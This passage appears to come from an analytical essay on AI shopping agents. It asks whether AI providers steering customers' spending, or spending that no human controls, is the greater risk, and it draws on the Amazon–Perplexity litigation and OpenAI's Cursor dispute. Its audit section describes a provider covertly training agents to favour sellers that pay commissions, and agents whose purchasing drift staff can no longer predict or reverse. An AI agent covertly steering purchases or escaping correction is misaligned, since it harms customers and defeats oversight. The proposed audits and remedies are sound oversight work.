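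Much of this depends on whether the people at the top are really in charge. Kulveit replied that in states and large corporations, the person nominally in charge is often more a servant of the institution. He expects institutions to align their AI systems with their own interests. Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. Kulveit answered that in governments, AI personally loyal to a president would amount to a dictatorship, which the state and its citizens would fight. This answer is less persuasive for companies, since a founder with most of the votes could redirect a company's AI with much less resistance.

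Competition could also constrain company leaders. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to displace people at every level who resist handing decisions over to AI, so a chief executive who slowed the company's agents down to check them might lose customers and then the job.

When Davidson tries to argue the opposing case, he adds two obstacles. A company that sells flattering AI might not admit this even internally, so its own executives would lack truthful advice. Rival countries might also be unable to verify each other's AI systems, because neither would allow the necessary access to its training data and code. He imagines about 20 leading developers in this case, but he expects power to be more concentrated, which would make coordination easier. Concentration therefore has opposite effects on the two dangers, because three dominant companies could agree on limits more easily than 20 could,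 but their customers would have fewer alternatives.

### What a provider can change

An AI provider can influence what customers buy without controlling their bank accounts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of the shopping assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. The assistant takes screenshots of a page on Amazon, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The user says what to look for, but Perplexity could change how every customer's assistant shops by changing those instructions.

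An update to the underlying model can have the same effect, even if the provider made it for unrelated reasons. Default settings, such as Anthropic's choice of auto mode for new sessions, matter because many customers keep them. Changing a setting also works only if the software applies the change. In November 2026, two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it kept recording the websites they visited after they had switched the recording off (CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*). The claim is unproven and concerns privacy, but an owner who sets an agent's spending preferences also depends on the provider to apply them.

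A provider can turn this influence into money through rankings and fees. Suppose a provider with 10 million customers switches one $5 monthly purchase per customer to a seller that charges 4% more and pays the provider a 10% commission. Each customer pays an extra 20 cents a month, too little for most to notice. The provider receives 52 cents per customer, or $5.2 million a month. It could steer these purchases openly by listing sponsored sellers first, or less openly by training the agent to prefer them.

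The provider can also suspend a customer or withhold new models. Suspension is the easiest of these actions to notice because the agent stops working, and a customer with another agent ready can limit the damage. A small change in rankings might continue unnoticed for years.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The companies that agents buy from also have power over those agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customers' accounts through Comet, whose agent can log in and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon called the system a security risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at its advertising.

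A federal judge in California barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It overturned the order on August 4. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice". The court left its decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

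The court held that Perplexity had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, because its users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers, with the agent as their tool. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had considered how federal law applies to such agents. The ruling treats the user as the one who acts, but it doesn't settle who has real authority over the purchase, since Perplexity's servers still guide each step.

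Amazon then relied more on contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, it had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said that outside agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages. Personalization can help shoppers, but it is also one way Amazon influences what they buy.

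The Perplexity case is ongoing. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1, the judge narrowed the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's iPhone and iPad assistant proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

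If Amazon wins, it will have more say over which agents its customers can use, whereas a Perplexity win would give customers more choice, though each agent's provider could still influence what they buy. Either way, identifiable companies would influence other people's spending. Like the banks' blocking of outside agents, this dispute is better evidence of a struggle between companies than of AI escaping human control.

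### OpenAI's reversal on Cursor

A provider's customer may also depend on another provider. The coding tool Cursor offers its users models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX, which also owns the rival AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the cutoff date.

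OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken their agreements with OpenAI. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but would not supply future models during the notice period.

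The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on November 12, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Users now have OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI says the agreement also contains stronger protections on how customers use its models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

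OpenAI could threaten to cut off all of Cursor's users over a dispute with Cursor's owner, but the users had some protection. Constantin reports that even after a cutoff, they could have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. Cursor's agents mostly write software, so the case is weak evidence about shopping, but a company that supplies the model for a purchasing agent could put a similar cancellation clause in its contract.

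Competition may have limited OpenAI's freedom here. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI didn't want to abandon a popular tool while trying to raise revenue before a stock market listing. If true, this modestly supports the idea that competition constrains people at the top. But companies ordinarily change decisions to avoid losing revenue, and OpenAI's executives could still reverse the policy when they chose to.

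### Tests that separate the two

Four tests can help distinguish control by a provider from spending that nobody controls.

| Test | A provider is in control | Nobody is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Does spending by unrelated owners shift together after an update? | Yes, if it uses updates to steer | Possibly, by accident |
| Does the shift profit the provider? | Usually | Only by chance |
| Can the provider's staff predict and reverse it? | Yes | No |
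| Does moving to a rival end it? | Usually, if owners can move | Often not, if rivals' agents behave alike |

A simultaneous shift suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it. The reversal in Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferred row of products, for example, may have been an unintended result of training. A provider can also profit from a change that helps customers. If an update makes an agent better at finding bargains, customers may buy more through it, and the provider will earn more commission. An auditor should therefore check whether customers paid higher prices or got worse products.

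The most informative test is whether the staff can predict and reverse the shift. Before each update, they could give an auditor a sealed forecast of which sellers will gain and by how much. If the forecast is right, they understand what they are changing. If it is wrong and they can still restore the old pattern, they can stop the agents but not steer them precisely. A provider that wants to hide its influence could submit a false forecast, so the auditor should also read internal messages about the update and any contracts with sellers.

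For the last test, the auditor could pay 200 randomly chosen customers to use a rival's agent for three months and record how long switching takes, what it costs and what they buy. Customers who could leave easily but stay may be satisfied, or they may not know that their agent favours certain sellers. To help distinguish the two, the auditor could tell half of a separate group of customers what the audit found and compare how many in each half leave.

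### A model update with a comparison group

Suppose provider A updates its purchasing agent in March, and an auditor suspects the new version favours an office supplier that pays A a 10% commission. The auditor compares 2,000 of A's customers with 2,000 customers of provider B, which didn't update its agent.

| Share of office spending that goes to the supplier | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
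| Provider A's customers | 20% | 29% | +9 points |
| Provider B's customers | 18% | 21% | +3 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the update for all nine points. But B's customers also bought more from the supplier, perhaps because it cut its prices. If A's customers would have followed the same trend without the update, their share would have reached 23%, so the estimated effect is

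(29 − 20) − (21 − 18) = 6 percentage points

If changes in individual customers' shares have a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(40² ÷ 2,000 + 40² ÷ 2,000) ≈ 2.5 points

The effect is therefore probably between 3.5 and 8.5 points. If A's customers together spend $50 million a month on office supplies, a six-point effect is worth $3 million in sales and $300,000 in commission a month.

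That margin covers only chance in which customers the auditor picked, not other events that affected A's customers alone, such as a discount for people who use A's agent. The auditor should check how much the gap between the two groups changed in months without an update. A six-point jump stands out if the gap usually changed by less than one point, but if it often changed by five, the update may have had little to do with the jump.

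B's customers are also a poor comparison if the update affected them indirectly. If demand from A's agents emptied the supplier's warehouse, B's agents might have bought from another supplier, which would make the update's effect look larger than it was. Customers who switched providers because of the update would also distort the comparison, so the auditor should keep each customer in their original group.

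A provider can produce better evidence by first releasing the update to a random half of its customers, then later returning a random group of them to the old version. If that group's share falls back to about 23% while the others stay at 29%, the staff can reverse the shift. If the group's share stays at 29%, the agents may be copying their own recent orders, as some did in the trading experiments, and restoring the old model won't be enough to reverse the shift.

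### What a concentration index can show

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Four companies with 25% each give an index of 4 × 25², or 2,500. One company with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

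Public data on AI models are patchy. Anthropic had 17.6% of OpenRouter's traffic after the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, which adds about 310 points to the index. The index would be about 2,010 if four other companies split the rest equally, but about 650 if 20 did, so one company's share is not enough to tell whether the market is concentrated. OpenRouter's traffic figures also count text processed rather than money spent. Providers' shares of agent-directed spending would be more useful, but they don't appear to be public.

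Even a complete index could mislead if it covered the wrong layer of the market. Suppose ten shopping apps each handle 10% of purchases, for an index of 1,000. If eight of them use one company's model and the remaining two use models from two other companies, the index for models is 80² + 10² + 10², or 6,600. Customers would see ten competing brands, but an update to the dominant model could affect 80% of purchases.

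The index also treats companies as independent, which they may not be. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports on a proposed class action in which AI users accuse the leading platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating. The accusation is unproven, but if companies did coordinate, customers would have less choice than the index suggests. A high score also doesn't establish that anyone is in control, because a monopoly's staff might be unable to predict what its agents will buy.

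### Why the remedies differ

When a provider uses its position to steer customers' spending, competition law can help. A regulator could make the provider disclose its commissions, forbid it from favouring its own products, or block its purchase of a rival. Customers could also leave more easily if they could take their spending limits, preferences and purchase records with them. They would still need new mandates, because AP2 ties each mandate to one agent's key. Being able to move this data doesn't help much if shops and banks admit only the largest provider's agent, so regulators would also have to decide when a business may turn an agent away.

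These remedies are much weaker when nobody controls the spending. Splitting one provider into five won't solve the problem if all five sell agents with the same unexplained preferences, and the added competition could make it worse by rewarding companies that drop human checks. A more direct remedy is to limit delegation, for example with spending caps, human review of large orders, and a rule that companies keep enough trained buyers to manage without agents.

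But limits on delegation do little to keep control from concentrating in a few companies. Suppose a rule required every provider to employ reviewers at a fixed cost of $20 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a provider that earns $2 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The rule might drive out the small provider and leave customers more dependent on the large one, whose managers would still choose which sellers to favour.

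### When both happen at once

Both conditions can hold in the same company. Suppose provider A's staff forecast that the March update would move two points of spending to the office supplier, because they had agreed to promote that supplier. The actual effect was six points. When staff restored the old model for a random group of customers, the effect fell to two points.

The owners did not choose any of the six points. The staff deliberately caused two of them, which is concentration of control. They didn't foresee another two but could undo them. The last two persist for reasons the staff don't understand. If the staff couldn't remove them by clearing the agents' purchase histories or changing the agents' instructions, those two points would be evidence of lost control.

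Control by a few companies can also lead to loss of human control. A few companies might first gain influence over their customers' spending, then hand their own decisions about updates, rankings and prices to AI systems to keep up with one another. Repeating the sealed forecasts would help detect this. If the staff's forecasts were usually right in the first year but no better than guesses by the fifth, the staff would be losing control without anyone else gaining it, even if the company's market share and profits had not changed.

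A regulator facing both conditions should require portability and a minimum standard of human review for every provider. If the cost of that review scaled with how much each provider's agents spend, the standard would not drive out small providers, and portability would let customers move to them.
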